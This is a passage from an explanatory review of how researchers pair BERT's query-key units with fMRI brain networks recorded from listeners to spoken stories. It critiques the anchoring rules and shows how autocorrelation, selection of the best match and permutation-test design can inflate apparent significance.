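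Dong shuffled the images before training, so the model could not use their order and instead groups voxels that tend to be active in the same image. Training on the time series of single voxels would need about a thousandth as many weights, but Dong preferred whole images because the timing of brain activity varies more between people than its location does. This reason is weaker for a story, which everyone hears at the same pace. But *Hierarchical Individual Naturalistic Functional Brain Networks with Group Consistency* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) compared both versions on recordings of 15 people watching a video, and whole images gave time series that agreed better between viewers.

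The size of the model is a concern because, with 50,000 voxels, the first layer alone would have 25.6 million weights to learn from 37,080 images, many of them nearly identical to the image before. Dong trained a smaller model, with 100 hidden units per layer, on at least 152,240 images for each task, from 865 people. Some of the resulting networks closely matched the maps from a standard analysis that used the known timing of the tasks. The BERT study had no equivalent check because a story has no such task timing.

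The extraction doesn't use BERT, so it can't tune the networks to the model. But it uses both stories and produces the same maps for each by design, so finding a sensible network in both "Pie Man" and "Shapes" isn't evidence that the network is stable. Training on one story and applying the maps to the other would test that.

### Independent components, dictionaries and atlases

Independent component analysis (ICA) and dictionary learning are simpler ways to obtain networks from the same data. Both approximate the recordings, a table X with one row per image and one column per voxel, as a product:

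X ≈ DA

Each column of D is a network's time series, and the matching row of A is its map. Many different pairs of D and A fit equally well, so each method adds a rule for choosing among them. ICA makes the maps as statistically independent as possible. Dictionary learning minimises the error plus an L1 penalty on A, so that each voxel belongs to only a few networks.

The rules give different results when networks overlap. Dong cites a comparison on artificial recordings, where the true networks were known. ICA did slightly better when the networks barely overlapped, but had trouble separating them when the overlap was moderate or large, while dictionary learning could still separate them. This is relevant to stories because the default mode and language networks lie close together in the temporal and parietal lobes. Dong objects that both methods are "shallow", meaning that they can't represent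 large networks built out of smaller ones. That is a drawback for studying how the brain is organised, but it is less clearly a drawback for labelling parts of a language model.

A researcher can also skip the extraction and take the networks from an atlas. The Yeo atlas divides the cortex into 7 or 17 networks, and the Schaefer atlas divides it into smaller parcels, for instance 400, each of which belongs to one of the Yeo networks. Both come from recordings of people at rest. The time series of a network or parcel is the average of its voxels. An atlas needs no training, so it gives the same networks every time, with names other laboratories recognise. But its networks can't overlap, and its boundaries may not match the areas that work together during a story. Averaging a whole network may also cancel out differing responses within it, which is a reason to prefer parcels.

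All these methods require choosing the number of networks. Choosing too few merges distinct networks, while choosing too many splits one network into fragments that share its matches. Having more networks also makes chance matches more likely. Using one series per head and the 17 Yeo networks would give only 2,448 correlations, compared with almost 1.2 million in the BERT study.

Xu and colleagues used a search algorithm to choose the model's size, allowing 2 to 10 layers and 100 to 800 hidden units. In ten runs it always chose three layers, with 120 to 150 units. The number of units is close to the size of the final layer in the BERT study. However, the algorithm minimised reconstruction error, and a model can reconstruct images well without separating them into networks that a neuroscientist would recognise. Xu and colleagues used 146 units per layer and later selected 43 "meaningful" networks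 from the last layer by hand.

*Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models* applies dictionary learning to the language model instead of extracting brain networks beforehand. This reduces the model's thousands of units to 64 typical time series. The paper then fits these series to every voxel of each listener separately and tests whether each voxel's fitted weights differ reliably from zero across the group. This produces one brain map for each series. Each map can cover any combination of areas, and the researcher only has to name it afterwards.

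### Naming a map

Liu and colleagues named their networks by looking at which areas were bright. This is a weak point of the study, because researchers in the survey by Uddin and colleagues often disagreed about names for the same picture. A researcher who expects to find a language network can also easily see one in a map. According to The Transmitter, there are more than 20 widely used ways of dividing the brain into functional areas, so a researcher who looks through enough of them will usually find a suitable name.

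Kong, Spreng and colleagues (2025) present a more systematic option in *A network correspondence toolbox for quantitative evaluation of novel neuroimaging results*. Their software uses the Dice coefficient to measure the overlap between a new map and the networks of existing atlases. It includes 16 atlases, according to The Transmitter's *New decoder tool translates functional neuroimaging terms across labs*. The Dice coefficient is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If a map covers 1,000 points on the cortex, an atlas network covers 600, and they share 400, the coefficient is 800/1,600, or 0.5.

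Two large maps will overlap somewhat by chance, so the toolbox runs a spin test. It treats the cortex as a sphere, rotates one map to many random positions, and recalculates the overlap each time. Rotating the map keeps the size and shape of its patches, which scattering its points at random would destroy. If few rotations produce as much overlap as the real position, the match is unlikely to be due to chance.

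*Brain-like Functional Organization* used this toolbox with the 17 Yeo networks. For one of the 64 series from Llama 3, it found increased activity in the language network and two salience networks, and decreased activity in part of the visual cortex. Someone naming the map by eye might have called it only "language". The toolbox lets another laboratory check the name, but it can't determine what a network does, and its result depends on how bright a point must be to count as part of the map.

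### What averaging keeps, and how to measure it

A language model produces the same series for every listener, so it can only match activity that the listeners share. Each listener's series contains a response to the story, which occurs at about the same time in everyone, and unrelated activity, such as stray thoughts and the effects of breathing. Averaging the series across listeners preserves the shared response and largely cancels out the unrelated activity, which differs from listener to listener.

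Intersubject correlation measures how much of the activity listeners share. Nastase and colleagues left out one listener at a time, averaged the series of all the others, and correlated this average with the series of the listener left out. In the auditory cortex, the correlation averaged 0.55 on the left and 0.49 on the right. It was also high in temporal and frontal language areas and extended into parts of the default mode network. They also used the measure to find bad recordings, and flagged 27 of the 891 scans because the correlation in the left auditory cortex was below 0.10 or peaked at a delay of more than three images. Such a delay might mean that the story had started at the wrong time.

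The same calculation gives an estimate of the noise ceiling, the best score that any model could reach. The other listeners' average stands in for a perfect model of the shared response. The right ceiling depends on whether the researcher tries to match single listeners or their average. Suppose the shared response makes up 10 per cent of the variance of a network's series in each listener, and everything else is independent. The correlations would then be:

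| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One listener with another | 0.10 |
| One listener with the average of 74 others | 0.30 |
| A perfect model with one listener | 0.32 |
| A perfect model with the average of 75 listeners | 0.94 |

A correlation of 0.4 would be above the ceiling for single listeners, but less than half the ceiling for the average. Liu and colleagues correlated their units with averages, so their results look much stronger than results from single listeners, and the two aren't comparable. A researcher can estimate the ceiling for an average by splitting the listeners into two groups and correlating the groups' averages. If that correlation is r, the ceiling is about √(2r/(1 + r)).

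It makes sense to calculate each network's intersubject correlation before pairing the network with anything. If a network's time series doesn't correlate between listeners, its average is mostly noise, and any unit that matches it does so by chance. A high correlation shows only that something in the story recording drives the network, which could be the plot or the loudness of the speaker's voice.

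### What averaging hides

Listeners can also respond to the same story in different ways. For another story in the collection, J. D. Salinger's "Pretty Mouth and Green My Eyes", the researchers told 20 listeners that the main character was having an affair and 20 others that his friend was only being paranoid.

They did this with a short passage that each group read beforehand. If a network became more active at some line in one group and less active in the other, averaging all 40 would make the network seem not to respond.

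People also differ in where their networks lie. Xu and colleagues trained their model on all the viewers together and then continued the training on each viewer separately. The individual maps resembled the group map more closely for the auditory network (similarity 0.68) than for the executive control network (0.49). So averaging across people at fixed positions probably blurs the networks for higher functions more than the sensory ones. Recording a few people for much longer and analysing each one separately can avoid this, and *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models* makes it possible.

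Shared response modelling keeps the large group but lets the positions vary. It approximates the recordings of listener i as

Xᵢ ≈ WᵢS

Here Xᵢ has one row per voxel and one column per image. S contains a small number of time series that all the listeners share, and Wᵢ contains listener i's maps. Suppose one voxel responds to the plot and its neighbour responds to the speaker's voice in one listener, and the two are swapped in another. Averaging the two listeners voxel by voxel gives both voxels the same mixture of plot and voice. Shared response modelling can recover both series because each listener has separate maps. It still discards responses that only one listener has, so it would not help with the two readings of the Salinger story unless the researcher modelled the groups separately.

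In the conference poster *From Anatomical Alignment to Shared Responses*, Wang, Ma and Fong (2026) tested this on 25 listeners to a story from Narratives. For each of 17 networks in the Schaefer atlas, they fitted the shared responses on one half of the story and tested them on the other half. This split is essential because the method chooses the maps to make the listeners agree, so they will agree too well on the data used for fitting. They then predicted the brain activity from the layers of GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The predictions were better for the reconstructed shared responses than for the original recordings. The highest correlation was 0.18, for the temporo-parietal network and layer 40.

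Some of this improvement is expected because the reconstruction removes activity that no language model could predict. The correlations are also small. The best accounts for about 3 per cent of the variance, and almost a third of the combinations of network and layer had correlations below 0.02. Still, the study suggests that averaging by position loses some of the response that listeners share.

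The individual series in S are unsuitable as anchors because rotating S and applying the opposite rotation to every listener's maps leaves the approximation unchanged. A single series is therefore as arbitrary as a single query-key dimension in BERT. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using S to reconstruct the activity in known areas.

### Signs of a poor extraction

Head movement can produce networks that have nothing to do with the story. Their maps often show a bright rim around the edge of the brain, where a small shift moves a voxel from tissue to fluid. The median movement between images in Narratives was low, at 0.13 millimetres, but some listeners moved much more. Nastase and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to drop images with more than 0.5 millimetres of movement, or whole scans. Averaging across listeners also reduces the effect of movement, unless something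 in the story, such as a joke, makes many of them move at once. Researchers can check for this by correlating each network's time series with the listeners' average movement.

An unreliable network may also disappear when the researcher repeats the extraction. A deep belief network starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce different maps. Kim, Jang and Lee, in *Test-retest reliability of spatial patterns*, noted that little research had examined whether maps from these models are reproducible. A reasonable test is to train the model several times, on different halves of the listeners, and pair each map with the most similar one from every other run. Only maps that recur across runs should be included in the comparison with the language model.

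Maps that mix several known networks are harder to judge. In the BERT study, network 57, the most frequent anchor for "Shapes", covers the working memory, salience and default mode networks, so a unit that matches it could have any of their functions, or none in particular. The mixture may be real, since these networks can become active together during a story, and Liu and colleagues wanted to capture such interactions. But the method also makes mixtures more likely, because each hidden unit in a deeper layer combines several from the layer below. Xu and colleagues found mostly simple, familiar networks in their first layer and combinations, such as visual with auditory, in their third. Liu and colleagues took all their networks from the third layer. For labelling attention heads, first-layer maps or a fixed atlas would probably have been better.

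## Pairing units with networks, and what the BERT study found

With one time series for every unit and every brain network, a researcher can correlate each unit with each network and arrange the results in a table. In the BERT study, this table had 9,216 rows, one per unit, and 128 columns, one per network, for each story. Liu and colleagues read it in two directions. Reading along a row gives the unit's anchor, the network with the highest correlation. Reading down a column gives each network an anchor too, the unit with the highest correlation. If rᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i and network j, then

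anchor of unit i = arg maxⱼ rᵢⱼ

anchor of network j = arg maxᵢ rᵢⱼ

where "arg max" means the choice of j or i that makes the correlation largest. Zhao and colleagues had already used both rules in their study of image-recognition networks.

Labelling a model requires matching each unit to a network, because this gives every unit an anchor. Matching each network to a unit picks out at most 128 units, but it is useful for finding the part of the model that best follows, say, the language network.

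### What the highest correlation leaves out

The correlations in this table are invented.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Unit 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Unit 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.60 |

Network A is the anchor for units 1 and 2, and network B is the anchor for unit 3. In the other direction, unit 2 is the anchor for network A, and unit 1 is the anchor for network B. Unit 1 is therefore paired with A when the matching starts from the units, but with B when it starts from the networks. Unit 1 is also the anchor for network C, with a correlation of only 0.10, because the rule gives every network an anchor even when no unit resembles it.

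The choice of anchor for unit 1 is also nearly a tie. Even if all 282 images in "Pie Man" were independent, a correlation of 0.45 would have a standard error of about 0.05, so a lead of 0.01 means very little. Another group of listeners could easily reverse it. If A were the language network and B the default mode network, this reversal would change the unit's label completely, even though its correlations had barely changed.

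Unit 3 is most strongly related to network C. Their correlation of −0.60 accounts for 36 per cent of the unit's variation, compared with 9 per cent for network B, the unit's anchor. The rule selects the network with the highest correlation, so it excludes C, which has the lowest. But a negative correlation can be just as informative as a positive one. For a query-key unit, it means that the dimension tends to lower the attention scores between nearby words when the network is more active.

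The sign of a correlation is sometimes only a convention. A change of basis can reverse the sign of a single number in the head output without changing the model's behavior, but every correlation of that number then changes sign. If this happened to unit 3, its correlations would become −0.15, −0.30 and 0.60, and its anchor would be network C. Brain networks from independent component analysis or dictionary learning have the same ambiguity, since reversing the signs of both a network's map and its time series leaves their product unchanged. It is safer to choose the correlation with the largest absolute value and record its sign separately.

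Negative relationships are common in real recordings. *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models* found that most of its brain maps involved several networks, often with increased activity in some and decreased activity in others. In each of the four models it tested, three to six of the 64 maps showed increased activity in the lateral visual cortex and decreased activity in the language network. For these maps, a rule that keeps only the highest positive correlation would register the visual cortex and miss the language network.

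### Thresholds and mutual best matches

One remedy is to ignore weak pairs. Liu and colleagues left out correlations below 0.25 when counting how often each network served as an anchor. This threshold is low, since a correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation. It would remove the pairing of network C with unit 1 in the example, but it would not resolve near-ties.

A threshold from one study also may not suit another. Zhao and colleagues repeated their analysis with different numbers of brain networks. In one set of film recordings, going from 64 networks to 256 raised the average correlation between the brain networks and their anchors in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, from 0.29 to 0.37, even though the recordings and the model stayed the same. A better threshold comes from scrambling the study's own data and measuring how high the correlations get by chance.

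A stricter approach keeps only mutual best matches, in which each member of the pair is the other's anchor. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) used this rule to find units that different image models share, and called such pairs "best buddies". In the example, only unit 2 and network A qualify. If we ignore the signs, unit 3 and network C do too.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to pairs of language models with up to 30 billion parameters. They correlated hidden feed-forward neurons over about 10 million tokens. The number of mutual matches grew steadily with model size, though more slowly than the number of neurons. As a control, they ran the same procedure on untrained models, which produced few matches and no consistent growth.

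The control is necessary because even random data always contain a mutual match, since the largest number in the whole table is the largest in both its row and its column. Correlations computed from 10 million tokens are also much more reliable than those computed from 282 brain images.

Another drawback of mutual matching for comparisons with the brain is that each network can belong to only one mutual pair, so at most 128 of BERT's 9,216 units (1.4 per cent) could get a label. *Rosetta Neurons* also describes a looser rule, which accepts a pair if each member is among the other's k best matches. A researcher could use a different k in each direction. For instance, a unit could keep its anchor if it is among that network's 72 best units, the number each network would have if the units were divided evenly.

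### Keeping all the correlations

A researcher can easily keep the information that the anchoring rule discards by storing each unit's full profile of 128 signed correlations alongside its anchor. The profile shows how much more strongly the unit correlates with its anchor than with the other candidates, and whether it has a strong negative correlation. It also lets researchers compare two stories without relying on which of two close candidates became the anchor.

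Profiles need some care because brain networks correlate with one another. Suppose networks A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and a unit has a correlation of 0.5 with A and 0.4 with B. It may look as if the unit follows both. But 0.4 is 0.5 × 0.8, which is what we would expect if the unit followed A and had no separate relationship with B. The partial correlation measures what is left of the relationship with B once A is held constant:

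(r_uB − r_uA · r_AB) / √[(1 − r_uA²)(1 − r_AB²)]

Here u is the unit. The numerator is 0.4 − 0.4, so the partial correlation with B is zero. If we hold B constant instead, the partial correlation with A is 0.33. This calculation is most useful for networks that overlap, as many did in the BERT study.

### Which layers matched best

In both stories, the average correlation between BERT's units and their anchors rose roughly linearly from the first layer to the last, while the number of units with correlations below 0.25 fell. Liu and colleagues judged almost all the correlations statistically significant, although the result depends on how one simulates chance.

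When each network was paired with its anchor, the unit that correlated with it most strongly, the correlations averaged 0.436 for "Pie Man" and 0.442 for "Shapes". A typical network's anchor thus accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in the network's time series. These anchors were most often in layers 10 to 12.

These averages are difficult to interpret because each correlation is the largest of 9,216. The spread between networks is more informative. The standard deviation was only 0.047 for "Pie Man" and 0.059 for "Shapes", so most of the 128 networks had a best match of about the same strength. Chance would give every network a similar maximum, whereas if the pairings reflected language processing, networks that respond strongly to language should have much better matches than networks that hardly respond to the story. Sorting the correlations by how consistently each network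 responded across listeners would help to distinguish these explanations, but Liu and colleagues did not do this.

It's also unclear which layer is most like the brain. On average, units matched best in the deepest layers, but the strongest single pair was in layer 8. Toneva and Wehbe compared whole layers and found that middle layers predicted brain activity best. In three of their image networks, Zhao and colleagues likewise found the highest average correlations in the third of four blocks of layers.

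The number of units can't explain the rise within BERT, because every layer has 768. The rise may occur because units in deeper layers change more slowly, since their inputs contain more information from the surrounding text. Slowly changing series correlate more strongly with brain recordings by chance. Comparing the units' autocorrelation across layers would be a quick check.

### The most common anchor changed with the story

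In "Pie Man", the most common anchor was network 89. This network includes Broca's area, a classic language area in the left frontal lobe, and the matching area on the right. It also includes the visual word form area, which is active during reading, and part of the visual cortex. In "Shapes", the most common anchor was network 57, the mixture of working memory, salience and default mode areas.

The visual areas in network 89 are surprising because the listeners weren't reading. Liu and colleagues cite studies that link the visual word form area to both language and attention, and others that found activity in the visual cortex during spoken language. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it only after seeing the map, and researchers can often find a study that connects a well-studied brain area with language.

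Liu and colleagues attribute the change of anchor to differences between the stories. According to their part-of-speech labels, more units connected nouns with determiners or verbs in "Pie Man", while more units involved pronouns and punctuation in "Shapes". They argue that "Pie Man" therefore engaged brain areas specialised for words and concepts, and "Shapes" engaged general-purpose areas that keep track of a developing context.

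A simpler possible explanation is that the two stories had different listeners, and a network's average time series may be noisier in one group than in the other. Less noise raises a network's correlations with any units that follow the shared response, so it becomes the best match for more of the units that correlate about equally with several networks. The counts may also exaggerate the difference. If many units in BERT have similar time series, a small change in one network's series could change hundreds of anchors at once. Computing each network's intersubject correlation for each story would show whether reliability changed along with the anchors.

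For interpretability, the most important question is whether individual units had the same anchor in both stories. A unit's weights do not change between stories, so a label that describes its function should usually apply to both. Liu and colleagues do not report in the main text how many of the 9,216 units had the same anchor, though this can be checked because the two stories share the same spatial maps.

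The number of unchanged anchors should be compared with the number expected by chance, which would be about 72 units if the anchors were spread evenly over the networks and unrelated between stories. An uneven distribution makes the expected number higher. The expected proportion is each network's share of the anchors in one story multiplied by its share in the other, summed over all networks. A network with 20 per cent of the anchors in each story would alone contribute 4 per cent, or about 369 units.

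A second check, which avoids the problem of near-ties, is to correlate each unit's 128-number profile for "Pie Man" with its profile for "Shapes". A unit with a stable relationship to the brain should have similar profiles in both stories, even if its anchor changed. Randomly chosen pairs of different units provide a benchmark. If a unit's two profiles are no more similar than those of different units, there is little reason to give it its own label.

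### The best pair in each layer

Liu and colleagues also picked out the pair with the highest correlation in each layer. The table summarises the brain networks in these pairs.

| Layer | "Pie Man" | "Shapes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditory, language and visual areas | Network 57 |
| 2 | Auditory, language and visual areas | Network 57 |
| 3 | Auditory, language and visual areas | Default mode |
| 4 | Auditory, language and visual areas | Language |
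| 5 | Visual and somatosensory areas | Network 57 |
| 6 | Visual and somatosensory areas | Default mode |
| 7 | Visual and somatosensory areas | Network 57 |
| 8 | Language and default mode | Network 57 |
| 9 | High-level visual and deeper brain areas | Language |
| 10 | High-level visual and deeper brain areas | Network 57 |
| 11 | High-level visual and deeper brain areas | Default mode |
| 12 | High-level visual and deeper brain areas | Default mode |

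The "Pie Man" column looks a little like a hierarchy. It begins with hearing and language and ends with areas such as the insula and putamen, which Liu and colleagues associate with emotion and other higher functions. The strongest of all the correlations is in layer 8, between dimension 51 of head 2 and network 126, which combines language and default mode areas. This pair is a mutual best match because neither member correlates more strongly with anything else.

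The order doesn't recur in "Shapes", where network 57 is the best match in six layers, ranging from the first to the tenth. The match in layer 1 is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that network 57 tracks context, because first-layer units have no context yet. That match must come from something simpler, such as the speaker's choice of words, or from chance.

Each entry in the table is also the largest of 98,304 correlations, one for each pairing of a layer's 768 units with the 128 networks. With so many candidates, a different pair might well come out highest in another group of listeners. Averaging the profiles of all the units in a layer would give a more stable summary, as would, to a lesser extent, listing the ten pairs with the largest correlations.

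### Limitations the study acknowledges

Liu and colleagues point out that BERT has access to later words and that fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) would change its weights. They suggest checking whether pairings are consistent across models, including fine-tuned models and one-directional ones such as GPT-3.

They also call for a stronger control experiment, such as one using brain recordings of people listening to a shuffled story. If BERT and the listeners both received the shuffled version and the correlations stayed as high, the pairings could not depend on the plot or, if the story was shuffled word by word, on sentence structure. Their remaining concerns are that averaging may lose information and that they interpreted only a few pairs, using a single linguistic property, part of speech.

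They do not list the change of anchor between stories as a limitation, since they treat it as a finding about the stories. This is reasonable in a study of the brain, where different stories should engage different networks. But the change is probably a more serious problem for labelling parts of a model than any limitation they list.

### The same rule in image and speech models

Zhao and colleagues focused more on the network-to-unit direction. In one example, a filter labelled "rock", which responded most to natural scenes, was the anchor for a brain network that earlier imaging studies had associated with places and navigation. They describe such labels as coarse. Another filter was labelled "bank vault".

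They also reported that image networks with higher average correlations recognised images more accurately. Across ten image networks, a straight line relating average correlation to accuracy accounted for over 70 per cent of the variation in each of four sets of film recordings. They suggested using similarity to the brain as a guide for designing better models.

However, image networks with more filters have an advantage in this comparison. The table shows the results for six of the ten networks on the first set of recordings, along with the number of filters in each network's last convolutional layer.

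| Image network | Filters | Average correlation, brain network to filter | Average correlation, filter to brain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 256 | 0.232 | 0.250 |
| VGG-16 | 512 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 0.242 | 0.247 |
| MobileNet V2 | 1,280 | 0.263 | 0.250 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 2,048 | 0.277 | 0.241 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.286 | 0.236 |

When each brain network is paired with the filter that correlates with it best, ResNet-50 offers eight times as many candidates as AlexNet, so its best correlation will tend to be higher even if its filters are no more like the brain. Pairing each filter with its best brain network instead gives 64 candidates in every case, and ResNet-50's lead over AlexNet disappears. The more accurate image networks also tend to have more filters, which may explain much of the reported link between accuracy and similarity to the brain.

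The fourth block of layers in ResNet-50 has twice as many filters as the third, so this problem does not affect the finding that the third matched the brain better. Comparing BERT with a larger language model would raise the same problem, but randomly sampling the same number of units from each model would avoid it.

In 2023, Zhou and several researchers from the BERT study extended the method to speech by pairing single hidden dimensions of Wav2Vec 2.0, a model that processes sound, with brain networks. The model's input is closer than BERT's to what listeners hear, but the speaker's voice alone can also more easily produce a match.

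In *Uncovering Brain-Like Hierarchical Patterns in Vision-Language Models through FMRI-Based Neural Encoding*, a different group, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2025), applied the query-key unit to models that combine images and text. They used recordings of 184 people watching film clips. They reduced the units of each model, or of each of its image and text branches, to 128 typical time series rather than giving each unit an anchor. They then used these series together to predict the activity of every voxel, keeping both positive and negative weights. A single frame fits within one fMRI image, so the units of an image model include every pair of image patches, whereas the units in the BERT study miss distant pairs of words. However, the average of the products is still computed only as a product of averages.

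The typical series from RoBERTa, a text-only relative of BERT, mostly matched the language network, and those from an image-only model mostly matched the visual cortex. This is some evidence that query-key units, at least in groups, carry information about the type of content. It doesn't validate labels for single units, and Ren and colleagues say the definition of the unit needs further testing against alternatives.

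## Testing whether a pairing exceeds chance

Every unit gets an anchor, even if the model and the brain have nothing in common, so to judge a pairing, researchers need to know how strong the best correlations would be by chance. They usually run a permutation test, scrambling the data to destroy any real relationship, recalculating the correlation, and repeating this thousands of times. The resulting correlations form the null distribution, and the p-value is roughly the share of them at least as high as the real correlation.

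Liu and colleagues ran such a test with 5,000 randomizations. For the units, they added a false discovery rate correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. At p < 0.01, 9,176 of the 9,216 units correlated significantly with their anchors in "Pie Man", and 9,097 did in "Shapes". They reported "p=0" for the best unit of each of the 128 networks in both stories.

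These results may be less conclusive than they look, because Liu and colleagues do not state in the main text what they scrambled in their randomizations. They might have shuffled single images, shuffled longer stretches, or shifted one series against the other. They also don't state whether they searched for the best match again after each scramble. These choices can determine whether nearly every unrelated unit passes the test or almost none do.

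### What "p=0" and 99 per cent mean

A permutation test can't give a p-value of zero, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. If there is no real relationship, the real result is just one more random draw. Among m scrambled results and the real one, it is equally likely to hold any of the m + 1 ranks. If b scrambled results are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is therefore

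p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

With 5,000 randomizations, the smallest possible value is 1/5,001, or about 0.0002.

The difference between zero and a very small p-value is trivial for one test but not for thousands. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero by chance, and they would stay significant after any correction, because zero multiplied by any number of tests is still zero. In the BERT study, about two units would get a p-value of zero by chance. With the correct formula, a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, would leave no significant units, because even the smallest possible p-value would become 0.0002 × 9,216, or about 1.8.

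The false discovery rate correction is milder. The usual version sorts the p-values and compares the k-th smallest with 0.01 × k/9,216. This has almost no effect when nearly every unit is significant. When 9,176 units pass, the threshold for the largest of their p-values is 0.00996, compared with 0.01 uncorrected.

This kind of correction only limits the proportion of false positives among the detections, so any particular unit could still be a false positive. *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation*, a tutorial on fMRI studies of films and stories, makes this point about voxels. At 1 per cent, about 92 of the 9,176 units could be false positives, and the correction doesn't identify which ones.

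Even a valid significant result would not establish a unit's label, because it would show only that the unit's correlation with its anchor network exceeds chance, not that it exceeds the correlation with the next-best network. A unit could correlate significantly with 40 overlapping networks, and the test would not show which one should be its anchor. If 99.6 per cent of units pass, including those in the first layer, which have no access to context, the test also can't help to separate the units that do something interesting from the rest.

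### The largest of many correlations

If two unrelated series each have N independent values, their correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√N. For the 282 images of "Pie Man", the standard deviation is 0.06, so a correlation of 0.15 would be unusual for a pair chosen in advance.

But the pairs were selected for their high correlations, which raises the correlation expected by chance. A unit's anchor is the most highly correlated of 128 networks. The largest of 128 independent random draws lies on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, so even a unit unrelated to the brain has an expected correlation of 0.15 with its anchor. A network's anchor is the most highly correlated of 9,216 units, which raises the expected chance correlation to 0.23, about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean.

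Selecting the best match is a fine way to propose a label, but it is a mistake to then test its correlation as if it had been the only candidate. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call this kind of mistake "double dipping" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, because researchers use the same data to select a result and then to evaluate it.

### Slow series correlate by chance

In a 2021 satire described in The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them*, the neuroscientist Guido Meijer reported that 70 per cent of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. Both the neurons' firing rates and the prices drifted slowly. Two slow series have only a few independent ups and downs, so they can easily correlate by chance, no matter how many measurements a researcher takes.

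The statistician Udny Yule described such "nonsense correlations" in 1926, using the correlation between the mortality rate and the share of marriages in the Church of England as an example. They also occur in neuroscience research. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* showed that neurons whose activity drifted at random could pass a test meant to identify neurons that represent how rewarding an action is, because the test treated successive trials as independent.

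fMRI recordings have the same problem because the haemodynamic response is slow. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, correlated a region in one person's resting brain with 114 regions in another person's. The two people had no common stimulus, so about 5 per cent of the correlations should have been significant at the usual threshold. The standard test found 35 per cent. After a correction for autocorrelation, it was 2.6 per cent.

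### A worked example

A formula that goes back to the statistician M. S. Bartlett gives the approximate variance of the correlation between two unrelated series:

Var(r) ≈ (1/N) Σₖ ρₓ(k)ρᵧ(k)

Here ρₓ(k) is the correlation between series x and the same series k images later, and the sum covers all values of k, positive and negative. Both autocorrelations are 1 at k = 0, so if either series has no autocorrelation at any other k, the sum is 1 and the variance is the usual 1/N. Chance correlations become larger only when both series change slowly. In the example from Afyouni and colleagues, the correction barely changed the result for one region of the insula, which had almost no autocorrelation.

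In the BERT study, both series change slowly because both include the haemodynamic response. If they were otherwise random from one image to the next, their autocorrelations for the standard SPM curve at a TR of 1.5 seconds would be roughly as follows.

| Distance in images | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation | 1 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.11 | Between −0.10 and 0 |
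| Its square | 1 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 in total |

Each distance except zero counts twice, once in each direction, so the sum is 1 + 2 × (0.77 + 0.36 + 0.10 + 0.01 + 0.04), or about 3.6. Dividing 282 by this sum gives an effective sample size of about 79, which means the 282 images carry about as much information as 79 independent ones.

| | Independent images | After haemodynamic smoothing |
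|---|---|---|
| Effective number of images | 282 | 79 |
| Standard deviation of a chance correlation | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Expected best of 128 networks | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Expected best of 9,216 units | 0.23 | 0.43 |

Liu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.25 when counting anchors. This would work well if the images were independent, because only about 16 of 9,216 unrelated units would exceed the threshold. With smoothing, about 7,500 of them would exceed it.

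The correlations for the networks are even closer to the values expected by chance. Their best units had an average correlation of 0.436 in "Pie Man", compared with 0.43 in the example. "Shapes" has 270 images, which raises the expected value to 0.44, and the observed average was 0.442.

This calculation is an illustration, not a reanalysis, and the close agreement is partly luck. It treats the 9,216 units as independent, but many have similar series. If they were equivalent to 1,000 independent units, the expected best correlation would fall to 0.36. However, the units' series are already autocorrelated before the smoothing, because the topic of a story changes slowly. If this reduced the effective number of images from 79 to 50, the expected best correlation among 1,000 units would go back up to 0.46.

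The spread of the results is weak evidence against pure chance. In the example, chance alone would give the best correlations of different networks a standard deviation of about 0.03, while the observed standard deviations were 0.047 and 0.059. Real responses to language in some networks could cause the larger spread, but so could differences in autocorrelation between networks or a smaller number of effectively independent units. Distinguishing these explanations would require a new analysis of the recordings.

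### How the design of the test decides the result

The share of unrelated units that would pass the permutation test depends heavily on the test's design, which is not described. Under the same assumptions, the table gives this share for four possible designs at p < 0.01, before any correction for the number of units.

| What the researcher does in each round | Correlation needed to pass | Unrelated units that pass |
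|---|---|---|
| Shuffle single images, recalculate the correlation with the original anchor | 0.14 | Nearly all |
| Shuffle single images, find the best of the 128 networks again | 0.23 | 95 per cent |
| Preserve the autocorrelation, recalculate the correlation with the original anchor | 0.26 | 72 per cent |
| Preserve the autocorrelation, find the best of the 128 networks again | 0.43 | 1 per cent |

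Shuffling single images destroys the autocorrelation, so correlations computed after shuffling are much smaller than those that arise by chance between real, smooth series. If a test used this shuffling and kept the original anchors, almost every unit would appear significant, even if BERT had nothing in common with the brain.

The test could also produce "p=0" for all the networks. In 5,000 rounds with 9,216 units each, the largest of the 46 million scrambled correlations would be about 0.33. The best match for an unrelated network would typically have a correlation of 0.43, so no scrambled correlation would reach it and the p-value would be zero.

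The significance that Liu and colleagues report can't count as evidence until someone knows which design they used, though none of this shows that the design was weak. With the strictest design, it would be surprising for all 128 networks to reach the smallest possible p-value, because their average correlation is so close to the chance level in the example.

### Ways to preserve the autocorrelation

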